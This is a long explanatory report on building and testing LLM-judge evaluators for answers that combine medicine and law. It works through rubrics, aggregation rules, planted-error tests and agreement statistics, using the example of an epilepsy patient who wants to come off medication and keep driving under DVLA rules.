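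There also seems to be no study of whether AI reviewers score interdisciplinary papers differently from single-field ones, a question Xiang's team examined for human reviewers. Researchers have found that AI reviewers are generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that 47 of 50 reviews a Llama model wrote of papers from ICLR, the machine-learning conference, contained phrases such as "highly recommend", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. If AI reviewers were equally generous to every paper, hybrid papers would be no better or worse off than single-field ones.

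A narrow range of scores is more worrying. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that LLM judges rate most research ideas somewhat above the middle of the scale and seldom give the very high or very low scores that experts do. In *IDRBench* (2025), researchers rated AI-written proposals that combined their own published work with another discipline's, and their ratings for integration clustered at the two ends of the scale. An LLM judge that kept to the upper middle would give both well-integrated and poorly integrated proposals fairly good scores. Human specialists who hedge about the unfamiliar half of a proposal produce much the same result.

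Researchers have started to give LLM judges criteria for interdisciplinary work. *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (2026) has a judge decide which of two ideas is more novel and which has more potential to solve the problem in the target field. Neither criterion directly addresses whether the borrowed method is compatible with that field. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) describes a design that could test a compatibility criterion. Four LLM judges score 70 research proposals on six dimensions, and the study compares how closely the judges and individual reviewers each agree with a human panel.

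### The case for specialists and the case against

Quirke and colleagues call their proposal for separate judges and routers "expert orchestration". They argue that specialists are easier to improve because a narrow domain has clearer standards and needs fewer tests, and that fixing one specialist doesn't affect the others. They also want systems to split complex requests into steps, so that people can monitor each step and replace any model they don't trust.

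Chu and colleagues found that splitting a task doesn't always help. Early in J-Zero's training, answers assembled from subtasks won 21% of comparisons with answers written in one go. Later they won 70% to 80%, which the team attributes to the model's growing ability to solve the subtasks.

Quirke and colleagues also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is right more than half the time. If each judge is right with probability p, the majority of three is right with probability

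3p²(1 − p) + p³

When three specialist judges vote independently and each has a 70% chance of catching an error, the majority catches it 78% of the time, but when each has a 30% chance, the majority catches it only 22% of the time. Specialists may well catch more than half of the errors in their own subject but fewer than half of the integration errors, which are mistakes in how an answer combines subjects. If so, a majority vote among them would catch fewer integration errors than a single specialist would.

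Specialist judges' errors may not be independent. Quirke and colleagues accept that many specialist models will derive from the same general models. Li and colleagues warn that judges can share gaps in knowledge with the systems they evaluate, in which case their agreement hides the error. A medical judge and a legal judge built on the same base model could both overlook the effect of a medication change on driving.

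One argument against routing is that a strong general model can apply both rubrics to the whole answer. This avoids routing errors and lets the model check directly how the answer's parts connect. In Qian and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model, beat all eight existing judge models on three of the four benchmarks. The researchers' own smaller judge beat DeepSeek on all four, so training a model to judge can still help. In Liu and colleagues' audit, Qwen3.6-27B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 1/300 of the cost, which weakens the argument that routing is needed to save money.

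Quirke and colleagues reply that specialists consistently outperform general models in high-stakes fields and make oversight easier. The results above don't support "consistently". The argument about oversight is stronger, since a separate verdict on the legal content is easier to inspect than one overall score. However, a general judge can also report a separate score for each criterion.

The general judge has weaknesses too. It can miss legal faults even with the right rubric, as GPT-4o's inflated marks for the Polish exam show, although GPT-4o is now an old model. Using a single judge also means that nobody catches its mistakes. Su and colleagues offer a compromise by using three specialists to train one judge, which can still read the whole answer.

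For now, the safer arrangement is to have a strong general judge read every answer in full and to use routing only to add specialists. If the router fails to flag a hybrid answer, the evaluator loses a specialist's opinion, but one judge has still read both halves together.

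## Scoring a combined medical and legal answer

A judge that reads the whole answer still needs a correct answer to compare it with, a rubric that covers the link between the fields, and a rule for turning marks into a decision. The driver with epilepsy has had no seizures for three years and asked how to come off medication and whether they may keep driving. Driving rules vary between countries, so the example below assumes the driver lives in Great Britain and has a car licence.

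### The correct answer

The medical guidance is *Epilepsies in children, young people and adults* (2022, last updated January 2025), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). In the chapter *Principles of treatment, safety, monitoring and withdrawal*, NICE recommends an individual assessment of the risk of further seizures once a person has gone two years without one. If there is any doubt, an epilepsy specialist should carry out the assessment. This driver therefore qualifies for an assessment, but not automatically for withdrawal.

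If the driver and doctor decide to go ahead, they should reduce the dose gradually, typically over at least three months, or longer for benzodiazepines and barbiturates. Someone who takes several medicines should stop them one at a time. If seizures return, they should reverse the last dose reduction and ask the specialist for guidance.

NICE also tells doctors to discuss the implications for driving, but the rules come from the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA). According to DVLA's *Neurological disorders*, a person with epilepsy may qualify for a car licence after a year without a seizure. However, people should not drive while coming off the medication or for six months after the last dose. DVLA's *Assessing fitness to drive* (2025) explains that the break from driving starts with the first dose reduction because the agency's expert panel considers the risk of a seizure as high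 during withdrawal as in the six months after it.

The driving advice therefore depends on the medical plan:

| What happens medically | Advice on driving a car |
|---|---|
| The driver stays on the same medication | May drive after a year without seizures |
| The driver switches to a medicine likely to work as well | No break from driving |
| The driver switches to a less effective medicine | Six months off, counted from the end of the changeover |
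| The driver withdraws from medication | Stop at the first reduction and wait until six months after the last dose |
| The driver has a seizure during withdrawal | Stop at once and tell DVLA |
| The driver withdraws, but has a long history of seizures only while asleep | The doctor decides whether to restrict driving |

A three-month reduction followed by a six-month wait means at least nine months without driving. With two medicines withdrawn one after the other, over three months each, it means at least a year. The reduction period comes from NICE and the waiting period from the DVLA, so the answer has to add them up.

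How the driver stops taking the medication can also change the legal position. After a seizure, a driver with epilepsy normally waits 12 months before driving again. If the seizure happened because of a documented withdrawal that a physician advised, DVLA may allow an earlier return, once the driver has been both back on the effective medication and free of seizures for six months. A driver who stopped without medical advice doesn't have that option. Even a driver who followed medical advice might not qualify, because NICE recommends reversing the last dose reduction after a seizure, whereas DVLA requires a return to the previously effective medication. DVLA would have to decide whether going back one step is enough, and a doctor or a lawyer working alone might not think to ask.

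The six-month wait gets its legal force from the doctor's advice, not from a fixed statutory ban. DVLA uses "should not" for withdrawal and "must not" for driving after a seizure, but it also states that patients have a legal duty to comply with medical advice on driving. An answer that called the wait either optional or an automatic ban would be wrong.

The six-month wait may soon change. The Honorary Medical Advisory Panel (2025), which advises the government on driving and disorders of the nervous system, agreed that the evidence supported cutting it to three months. DVLA agreed to consider this, but its November 2025 guide kept the wait at six months. A model that had learned the panel's view could wrongly give three months as the rule. If DVLA does change the rule and the rubric isn't updated, correct answers will lose marks. DVLA usually updates the guide every 12 months, so the rubric's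 owner should date it and check the figure before each use.

A good answer would tell the driver not to change the dose on their own, to ask for an assessment that takes driving into account, and to plan for at least nine months without driving if they go ahead. It would also tell them to stop driving at once and inform DVLA if they have any seizure. The government's public page, *Epilepsy and driving*, lists a fine of up to £1,000 for failing to report a condition that affects driving. DVLA's passages on withdrawal don't make clear whether a driver must report a planned withdrawal, so a careful answer would suggest asking DVLA.

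### How HealthBench and PRBench build their rubrics

The best-known rubrics for health and legal answers come from two benchmarks whose methods are worth copying. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations. It drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned points to each criterion, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for something it shouldn't. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) quotes two of these criteria. One gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and the other deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

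*PRBench* has 600 finance tasks and 500 legal tasks, and its rubrics came together in these steps:

1. A professional wrote a realistic question in their own specialty, such as one a client might ask.
2. The same person wrote 10 to 30 criteria. They first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level, from −10 to +10.
3. A second expert in the field reviewed and edited the work, and software checked that the criteria followed the rules for a good rubric.
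4. Independent experts marked each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree". They agreed with 93.9%.

An LLM judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If w_i is the weight of criterion i, and I_i is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

score = Σ w_i I_i / (sum of the positive weights)

Under the formula, points earned on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. An answer can therefore omit the most important instruction and still score well, unless the rubric gives that instruction a very large share of the points.

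Neither benchmark has a category for links between medicine and law. *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists HealthBench's seven themes: emergency referrals, context seeking, global health, health data tasks, response depth, responding under uncertainty, and communication suited to the reader's expertise. Two of these come close to covering such links. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), context seeking tests whether a model asks for missing clinical details, and global health tests whether it adapts advice to local resources, norms and diseases. A model could do well on both without mentioning a driving licence. A few of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations may well involve driving, but a high overall score wouldn't show that a model had handled them correctly.

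PRBench's closest category is "Application of Law to the Facts", which covers what the law requires or permits in the given circumstances. A plan to withdraw medication is one of those circumstances, so a lawyer could write a criterion about it. But no legal category covers the effect of the law on a medical choice, as when the driver decides to stay on medication because they would lose their job if they went nine months without a car. The recruitment method also makes such criteria unlikely, since each professional wrote only on topics that matched their expertise.

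*GAPS* (2025) instead criticises HealthBench for using weights that people chose by hand, with no formal link to medical guidelines. For a question like the driver's, an operator can tie nearly every criterion to a sentence from NICE or the DVLA, but must still use judgement to set the weights.

### A rubric in three parts

The rubric needs separate parts for medicine, law and integration. The integration part covers whether following the medical advice changes the driving advice, and whether the answer says so. PRBench requires each criterion to test exactly one thing and to contain all the information needed to score it. Used as a single criterion, the integration question would test two things and leave the judge to work out the driving rule. The rubric's writers should instead answer the question themselves and turn the result into separate statements that a judge can look for.

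The rubric below does this, with 10 points for each part. The points and the marks for the two answers are invented.

| Part | The answer says that... | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | the driver should not stop without medical supervision | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | the dose should come down gradually | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | a doctor should first assess this driver's own risk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | the reduction typically takes at least three months | 2 | 2 | 0 |
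| | a returning seizure means reversing the last reduction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal | any seizure means stopping driving at once | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | the driver must tell DVLA about a seizure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | a car licence normally requires a year without seizures | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | bus and lorry licences have much stricter rules | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | these are the rules for Great Britain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integration | the driver should not drive while reducing the dose | 3 | 0 | 3 |
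| | the driver should not drive for six months after the last dose | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| | the two periods add up to at least nine months | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | driver and doctor should discuss driving before deciding | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Answer A gets 9 for medicine, 8 for law and 2 for integration. It has a detailed section on reducing the dose and a tidy section on driving with epilepsy. Between them, it suggests mentioning driving to the doctor. The legal section gives only the rule about a year without seizures, so a driver who has gone three years without one would reasonably conclude that they can drive throughout the withdrawal.

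Answer B scores 7, 7 and 8. It is vaguer about the medical plan, but it includes the advice to stop driving when the dose is first reduced and to wait six months after the last dose. It leaves out how long the reduction takes, so it can't include the nine-month total.

Every sentence in answer A is true. A negative criterion, such as minus 10 for telling the driver to keep driving during withdrawal, would miss the problem because A never says that. This kind of integration error is an omission, so only a criterion that checks for the missing statement will catch it.

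An operator could instead put the two withdrawal criteria in the legal part, since DVLA's guide has a heading on the subject and a legal judge with the guide could find the rule. The criteria shouldn't appear in both parts, because the answer would then lose points twice for one mistake. A separate part makes the failure easier to see and gives the writers a place for facts that come from neither source alone, like the nine-month total.

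### Which answer wins under each rule

The choice of answer depends on the aggregation rule and on whether anybody has marked integration at all.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two specialists | 8.5 | 7.0 | A wins |
| Minimum of the two specialists | 8 | 7 | A wins |
| Mean of the three parts | 6.3 | 7.3 | B wins |
| Minimum of the three parts | 2 | 7 | B wins |
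| At least 6 in every part | Fails | Passes | Only B passes |
| Human review if the two specialists differ by more than 3 points | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0 | No review of either |

With only two specialists, even taking the lower of their scores gives a higher result to the answer that could put a driver on the road at the wrong time, because nobody has collected the information a stricter rule would need.

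The mean of three parts puts B first but has two weaknesses. One is that the result depends on the weight given to integration. If the weight is w, and the two specialists share the rest equally, the totals are

A = 8.5(1 − w) + 2w and B = 7(1 − w) + 8w

B wins only when w is above 0.2. An operator who considered integration minor and gave it 10% of the marks would still choose A. The other weakness is that ranking the answers doesn't establish whether either is safe. If the pass mark is 6, A passes with 6.3, and the driver gets it when no other answer is available.

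Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem within medicine in *ClinConsensus*. They argue that average accuracy on a rubric can reward "scattered partial correctness" in answers that leave out key safety checks. Each of their 2,500 Chinese medical cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria. An answer that meets s criteria scores (s − 9)/21 if s is at least 10, and zero otherwise. Meeting 15 criteria therefore earns 29% instead of 50%. Across 11 leading models, average accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, but scores under this rule ranged from 17.8% to 32.9%.

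Answer A would still pass a threshold on the total, with 19 of the 30 points in the example. Zheng and colleagues' criteria are unweighted, so an answer can pass their threshold by meeting any 10 of them, even if none of the 10 concern safety. They acknowledge that the score doesn't capture how serious an error is and isn't meant as a pass mark for real use. For hybrid answers, the threshold has to apply to each part.

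### When both specialists miss the error

Specialists may miss most integration errors if integration has no separate mark. If the medical and legal specialists each catch such an error 10% of the time, independently of each other, then both would miss it in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), only one would object in 18%, and both would object in 1%.

Sending disagreements to a human therefore isn't enough. It would pick up the 18 answers that split the specialists but overlook the 81 that they both accepted. If the judges have similar gaps in their knowledge, as Li and colleagues warn, both are more likely to miss the error. With a correlation of r between the two judges, the chance that both miss it is 0.81 + 0.09r, which rises to 90% when they always miss the same errors.

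Adding more specialists of the same kind is an inefficient way to catch integration errors. It would take 12 independent specialists to match one judge who catches these errors 70% of the time. It is better to use a judge whose task is to check the link between the medical and legal parts of the answer, and to give that judge the guidance from both fields.

Large gaps between specialists' marks are also weak evidence of an integration error. Suppose each mark has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Two specialists marking an answer with equally good halves would then differ by more than 3 points about 16% of the time. For answer A, whose halves deserve 9 and 8, they would do so about 20% of the time. The rule would therefore send many sound answers to a human, and it would send A only slightly more often than those.

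Disagreement is more useful when both judges have marked the same criterion. If only one finds the instruction not to drive during withdrawal, somebody can settle the matter by reading the answer. But two judges who disagree are tied, so the operator has to decide in advance who breaks a tie. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) points out that most disagreements in HealthBench's data on physicians' agreement were ties, because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. For a criterion that protects people from serious harm, one judge's objection should be enough to hold the answer back until a person has looked at it.

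### What the minimum costs

The minimum of the three parts gives the right result for answers A and B, but it is biased against hybrid work. It picks out whichever mark has had the worst luck. If the parts all deserve the same mark μ, and each mark has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is

- two judges: μ − σ/√π ≈ μ − 0.56σ
- three judges: μ − 3σ/(2√π) ≈ μ − 0.85σ

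Suppose an answer deserves 7 in every part and σ is 1.5.

| Number of marks | Expected minimum | Chance that every mark is 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| One (a single-field answer) | 7.0 | 75% |
| Two | 6.2 | 56% |
| Three | 5.7 | 42% |

The hybrid answer is as good as the single-field one but passes little more than half as often. The same thing happens when a grant proposal needs approval from several specialists. The effect mainly lowers the scores of balanced answers. With this much noise, answer B's expected minimum drops from 7 to about 6, while A's stays close to 2 because its weakest part is far below the others. The reduction is smaller if the judges' errors tend to go in the same direction, for example because all the judges give higher scores to clear writing. If the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction for three judges is 0.60σ instead of 0.85σ.

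An operator can compensate by lowering the pass mark for hybrid answers. In the example, a pass mark of 5.0 for each of the three parts brings the pass rate back to 75%. Subtracting the average loss of 0.85σ would lower the pass mark too far, to 4.7, because the minimum of three marks varies less than a single mark does.

Lowering the pass mark lets more bad answers through. Suppose an answer deserves 7 for medicine and law but only 3 for integration. It passes 1.3% of the time when the pass mark is 6, and 7.5% of the time when the pass mark is 5. The higher rate may be acceptable for advice on formatting a CV but not for advice on driving with epilepsy.

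Reducing the noise is safer. If three independent judges score each part and the operator averages their scores, the good answer passes the original threshold of 6 about 67% of the time instead of 42%, and the flawed one almost never does. The improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes, and running one model three times may just repeat the same mistake.

### Pass marks and compulsory criteria

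Separate pass marks for each part work like taking the minimum score when they are all equal, but the operator can also set them according to the harm that a failure would do. An answer to the driver's question might need only 5 for law but 7 for integration. But a pass mark doesn't guarantee that the answer includes any particular statement. An answer that omitted the instruction not to drive during the reduction, but met the other three integration criteria, would score exactly 7 for integration and pass.

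The operator should therefore make a few criteria compulsory. Three are well justified for this question: no stopping the medication without medical supervision, no driving during the reduction, and no driving for six months after the last dose. An answer that missed any of them would fail, whatever its marks on the other criteria. The wording has to allow for the exceptions in the guidance. For example, if the driver had said that all their seizures happened during sleep, an answer that left the driving restriction to their doctor would be correct.

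The list of compulsory criteria should be short, because each one adds a chance of rejecting a good answer. If a judge recognises each required statement 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes all three checks on a three-item list 86% of the time, but passes all ten on a ten-item list only 60% of the time.

Pass marks should be based on evidence of how good answers score. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write answers to 285 of their cases and had other physicians mark them. The answers met an average of 10.19 out of 30 criteria, or 34%, and the threshold of 10 comes from this result. A pass mark of 60% would have failed the average physician. For hybrid questions, an operator could ask a doctor and a lawyer to write answers together, then have those answers marked on all three parts. However, busy experts write short answers and leave out things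 they know, so a pass mark based on their work may be too lenient on safety, which the compulsory criteria guard against.

### When specialists penalise each other's material

Specialists can also be too harsh on a hybrid answer. A medical judge may treat three sentences about licences as padding, and a legal judge may do the same with dose reductions. Rubrics can encourage this. PRBench allows negative points for irrelevant material, such as a discussion of a section of the US tax code with no bearing on the question, and deducts 1 to 3 points for minor tangents. That penalty is reasonable in a legal rubric, but a legal judge who sees only the legal half of a hybrid question could apply it to the medical half of the answer.

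The penalty would probably fall hardest on integrated answers. Answer A keeps its subjects in separate sections, so each specialist can skip the other's. Answer B explains the driving restriction as part of the medical plan, so neither specialist can avoid the unfamiliar material. Suppose each takes 2 points off B and none off A:

| | Medical | Legal | Integration | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
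| Answer A | 9 | 8 | 2 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Answer B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.0 | 5 |

A now has the higher three-part mean. B still has the higher minimum, but if answers are scored by their minimum, both fail at a pass mark of 6. An operator who saw only the final decisions might conclude that the model was bad at hybrid questions, even though the judges had penalised it for doing what the question required.

The remedy is to show every specialist the whole question and tell them not to reward or penalise material outside their part. Only the judge who assesses integration should take off points for irrelevance, and only for material that has no bearing on any part of the question, such as a long history of epilepsy drugs.

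### A procedure from rubric to decision

An operator can put these pieces together as follows.

1. Establish the facts that determine the answer, including the country, the type of licence and the date. If the question leaves out something that would change the advice, such as whether the seizures happen only during sleep, the rubric should reward an answer that asks about it or covers both cases.
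2. Collect the current official guidance from each field and record when each source was last updated.
3. Have a doctor and a lawyer write their own parts of the rubric. Then have them meet and go through every medical recommendation, asking whether it changes the legal position, and through every legal rule, asking whether it might change the medical choice. Each "yes" becomes an integration criterion.
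4. Choose a few compulsory criteria, and set the pass mark for each part from answers that experts have written. Adjust for the number of marks that an answer must pass.
5. Have a general judge read the whole answer and mark all three parts. Add specialists for their own parts, and a second judge for the compulsory criteria.
6. Check the compulsory criteria first. Reject the answer if both judges find that it misses one. Send it to a person if they disagree.
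7. Apply the pass marks. Reject an answer that is clearly below one of them, and send it to a person if a mark is so close that ordinary noise could have decided the result.
8. If several answers pass, use the three-part mean to choose between them. A mean is less risky at this point because every remaining answer has met the minimum standard.

A person should also make the decision if the official sources conflict, have recently changed, or don't cover the case, or if a question combines fields for which nobody has written a rubric. These cases need review even when the judges agree. The operator should also send reviewers a random sample of accepted answers, since no other step here can find errors that every judge missed.

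The best reviewer is one person with both kinds of expertise. For the driver's question, this could be an epilepsy specialist who regularly advises patients about driving, and a lawyer may be unnecessary. Similarly, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, advises those who are unsure about a patient's fitness to drive to consult an experienced colleague or DVLA's medical adviser.

Some answers need a doctor and a lawyer to review them together. Suppose a doctor asks an AI model what to do about a patient who keeps driving during withdrawal, against advice. The doctor has a duty of confidentiality, but under the Council's guidance should contact the DVLA if the patient's refusal to stop exposes others to a risk of death or serious harm. Judging the answer means estimating the risk of a seizure and deciding whether that risk justifies disclosure. The two reviewers should read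 the whole answer, discuss it and sign a single decision with reasons. If they worked separately and the operator averaged their marks, each could approve their own half, and the evaluator would again accept answer A.

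## Testing an evaluator on hybrid cases

An operator should test an evaluator by planting errors in good answers and seeing which ones it catches. The operator can't tell from the rubric alone whether the evaluator will reject, for example, an answer that gets the driving rule wrong for someone coming off medication. The test should be run before relying on the evaluator, and again whenever the model, prompt, rubric or official guidance changes.

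### Five versions of each case

Each case starts with an answer that experts in both fields accept. The operator then makes four copies and changes one thing in each. For the driver with epilepsy, the set might look like this:

| Version | Change | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | Pass |
| Medical error | Says the driver can stop the tablets overnight | Reject |
| Legal error | Says there is no need to tell DVLA about a seizure | Reject |
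| Integration error | Replaces the ban on driving during withdrawal with the ordinary rule of a year without seizures | Reject |
| Irrelevant material | Adds an accurate paragraph on the history of epilepsy drugs | Pass |

The integration error takes the most care to write because each half has to be right on its own. To check this, the operator can show a doctor only the medical half and a lawyer only the legal half. Both should accept what they see, but someone who knows both fields should reject the whole. If the lawyer rejects the legal half, the version contains an ordinary legal error.

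The faulty versions should be about as long as the correct one, since LLM judges tend to favour long answers. Their errors should also be subtle. In *ReFACT* (2025), a test of invented scientific claims, models located the false passage much more easily when a statement had been negated than when a technical term had been swapped. A test that relies mostly on inserting the word "not" would therefore overstate the judge's ability.

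An AI judge can mark all five versions, each in a fresh session. A human reviewer who saw two versions of one answer would notice the difference, so each reviewer should see only one version of each case. Five groups of reviewers can cover every version of every case if the operator rotates the versions among them.

### Comparing arrangements

The operator should run every version through every arrangement being compared and record the detection rate (the share of faulty versions rejected) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound versions rejected). The invented figures below show why each kind of error needs its own row.

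| Share rejected | Two specialists | One general judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6% | 9% |
| Medical error | 88% | 80% |
| Legal error | 86% | 78% |
| Integration error | 19% | 70% |
| Irrelevant material | 21% | 10% |

The general judge gives the right verdict on 82% of all versions and the specialists on 73%. Without the integration row, the specialists would lead by 87% to 85%, and the operator would probably choose them.

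The 19% figure overstates how often the specialists detect the integration error. They also reject 6% of correct versions, so some of their rejections of the faulty versions must be for other reasons. The operator should count a detection only if the judge's explanation identifies the planted fault. The operator should also report how often a judge rejects the faulty version and passes its correct twin, because a judge that rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate without getting any pair right.

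A single summary figure can improve even when an evaluator misses more faults. When Liu and colleagues removed the preview of results from GPT-4o-mini's prompt, its agreement with human labels improved. Its false alarm rate fell from 77% to 7%, but it missed 60% of faulty queries, up from 14%. That might suit a company that wants fewer interruptions, but it would be a poor choice for checking medical advice.

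Two further comparisons help to locate a fault. The operator can run the test once with the judges the router chooses and once with the right judges assigned by hand, and any improvement in the second run shows how much bad routing affected the results. If the system saves every judge's marks, the operator can also recalculate the verdicts using a mean, a minimum or a compulsory criterion without calling any judge again.

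### Published tests with planted errors

The closest published test is *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which draws 2,092 items from six sources, including medical and legal exam questions. It has 523 items for each of four types of error. One type deletes an essential condition, such as a contraindication or an exception for one jurisdiction, but leaves the text looking complete. This resembles the fault in an answer that never mentions the break from driving. However, the medical and legal items come from separate sources, so the test doesn't cover errors that depend on both fields.

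Omissions should be counted separately from false statements, even within one field. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) planted errors in radiology reports and checked how many of the errors AI judges found. The judges found most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings whenever a report had more than one. Many integration errors are omissions, so a judge's success at catching false statements may be weak evidence that it can catch integration errors.

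*Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on biological pathways, reports a much easier test. An AI judge decided whether a planted error was still present after a model had tried to repair it, and it agreed almost perfectly with two biologists on 20 items. But the judge was given both the original and the corrupted statement, so this setup is useful for checking that a planted error is present, but not for estimating how often a judge would notice one unaided.

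None of these tests includes an integration error, so an operator should expect to have to build the test cases.

### How far to trust the experts

Planted errors are especially useful because the operator knows where they are. But an expert still has to confirm that the original answer was sound and that the change made it wrong, and experts make mistakes. Liu and colleagues found what they considered bugs in 27 of 106 database queries that experts had written as correct answers for a public benchmark. One query returned the youngest person instead of the oldest. An independent annotator confirmed 23 of the 27.

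Bad labels can make a good judge look mediocre. Suppose a judge catches 85% of real integration errors and rejects 5% of sound answers. If a tenth of the answers labeled as errors are actually sound, its measured detection rate will be 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 5% = 77%.

Labels are even less certain when nobody has planted anything and experts must judge overall quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) describes a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

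At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement across all comparisons was 49%. It reached 68% only among judgements that the researcher had revised after discussion and marked as "strong" confidence. Requiring a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale raised it to 83%, but left fewer than 20 comparisons between proposals written for the same question.

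Some of the disagreement came from error. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both kinds of error. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Short review times may also have contributed. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal.

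All these proposals belonged to one field, and specialists are unlikely to agree more easily on labels for hybrid work. If they are least confident about how the parts fit together, filtering by confidence will remove the cases that the operator most needs.

The operator therefore has to choose between labels from people trained in both fields and labels agreed by two specialists. It can use the planted errors to compare them. Both groups label the same answers without knowing which are faulty, and the specialists write down their own verdicts before they talk. If the dually trained people find clearly more of the planted integration errors, they should label the real answers too. If there is little difference, the operator can use specialist pairs, who are usually easier to recruit. If both groups accept a planted error, the operator should check it again, because it may not be an error.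 With a single labeller, as in Biskupski and Kleber's audit, the operator cannot tell how uncertain the labels are.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose a dually trained expert and a specialist pair each label 100 answers:

| | Pair: error | Pair: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: error | 20 | 10 | 30 |
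| Expert: no error | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.80. If each had handed out the same number of "error" labels at random, they would both have said "error" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both "no error" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The chance agreement p_e is therefore 0.58, and

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

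Kappa depends on how common errors are. Suppose that in another sample the two sides agree on 2 errors and 88 sound answers, and each reports 5 errors that the other doesn't. They agree on 90 of 100 answers, but kappa is only 0.23, because two sides that rarely report errors will often agree by chance. A kappa from a test set full of planted errors therefore isn't comparable to one from everyday traffic. Kappa also can't show the kinds of errors that both sides miss.

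### How many cases

Suppose the operator wants to tell an arrangement that catches 70% of integration errors from one that catches 85%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and a 5% risk of finding one when none exists. If each arrangement gets different cases, the number for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.85 − 0.70)² ≈ 118

or 236 in total. Putting the same cases through both arrangements usually takes fewer, because only the cases on which they differ help to separate them. If b is the share that only the better arrangement catches, c the share that only the other catches, and d = b − c, then

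n = (1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − d²))² / d²

| Caught only by the better arrangement | Caught only by the other | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5% (unrelated verdicts) | 10.5% | 124 |
| 20% | 5% | 85 |
| 15% | 0% | 50 |

The operator won't know these shares in advance, but a pilot with about 30 cases gives a rough estimate. Detecting smaller differences takes far more cases. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen3.6-27B with Claude Opus 4.7 on 96 queries where the two disagreed. Qwen was right on 57 and Opus on 39, a difference that could still be due to chance (p = 0.082). They calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 in kappa would take about 380 queries.

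These figures assume independent cases. Ten rewordings of each of 12 questions make 120 items, but a judge that misses an error in one wording will often miss it in the next. If the correlation between results on the same question is 0.3, the 120 items carry about as much information as 120 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 32 independent ones. Running a model three times on one answer doesn't triple the number of cases either.

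### Replacing a judge with a newer model

A newer model may not improve an evaluator, so the operator should put it through the same test first. The final *TASTE* benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with 77% of these labels. The best of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%.

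The other 18 scored within the margin of error of guessing, including models released after Fable 5, such as Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The benchmark is too small to show that the newer models are worse. A judge guessing on 92 pairs would have a 95% chance of scoring between about 40% and 60%, and the true range is wider because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. Fable 5's lead could be partly luck, although the model did improve from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time. The results do show that progress in general ability hasn't clearly improved this kind of judging.

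A new evaluator's score is easier to interpret alongside a weak baseline and a strong one. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, compares the systems on each task with a deliberately weak submission and with the best of at least two attempts by human experts. For an evaluator of hybrid answers, the weak baseline could be a simple keyword check and the strong one a person trained in both fields.

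An evaluator's errors sometimes come from its input rather than the model. The models in *TASTE* gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Both checks are cheap, so they are worth running before paying for a new judge.

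### Monitoring in use

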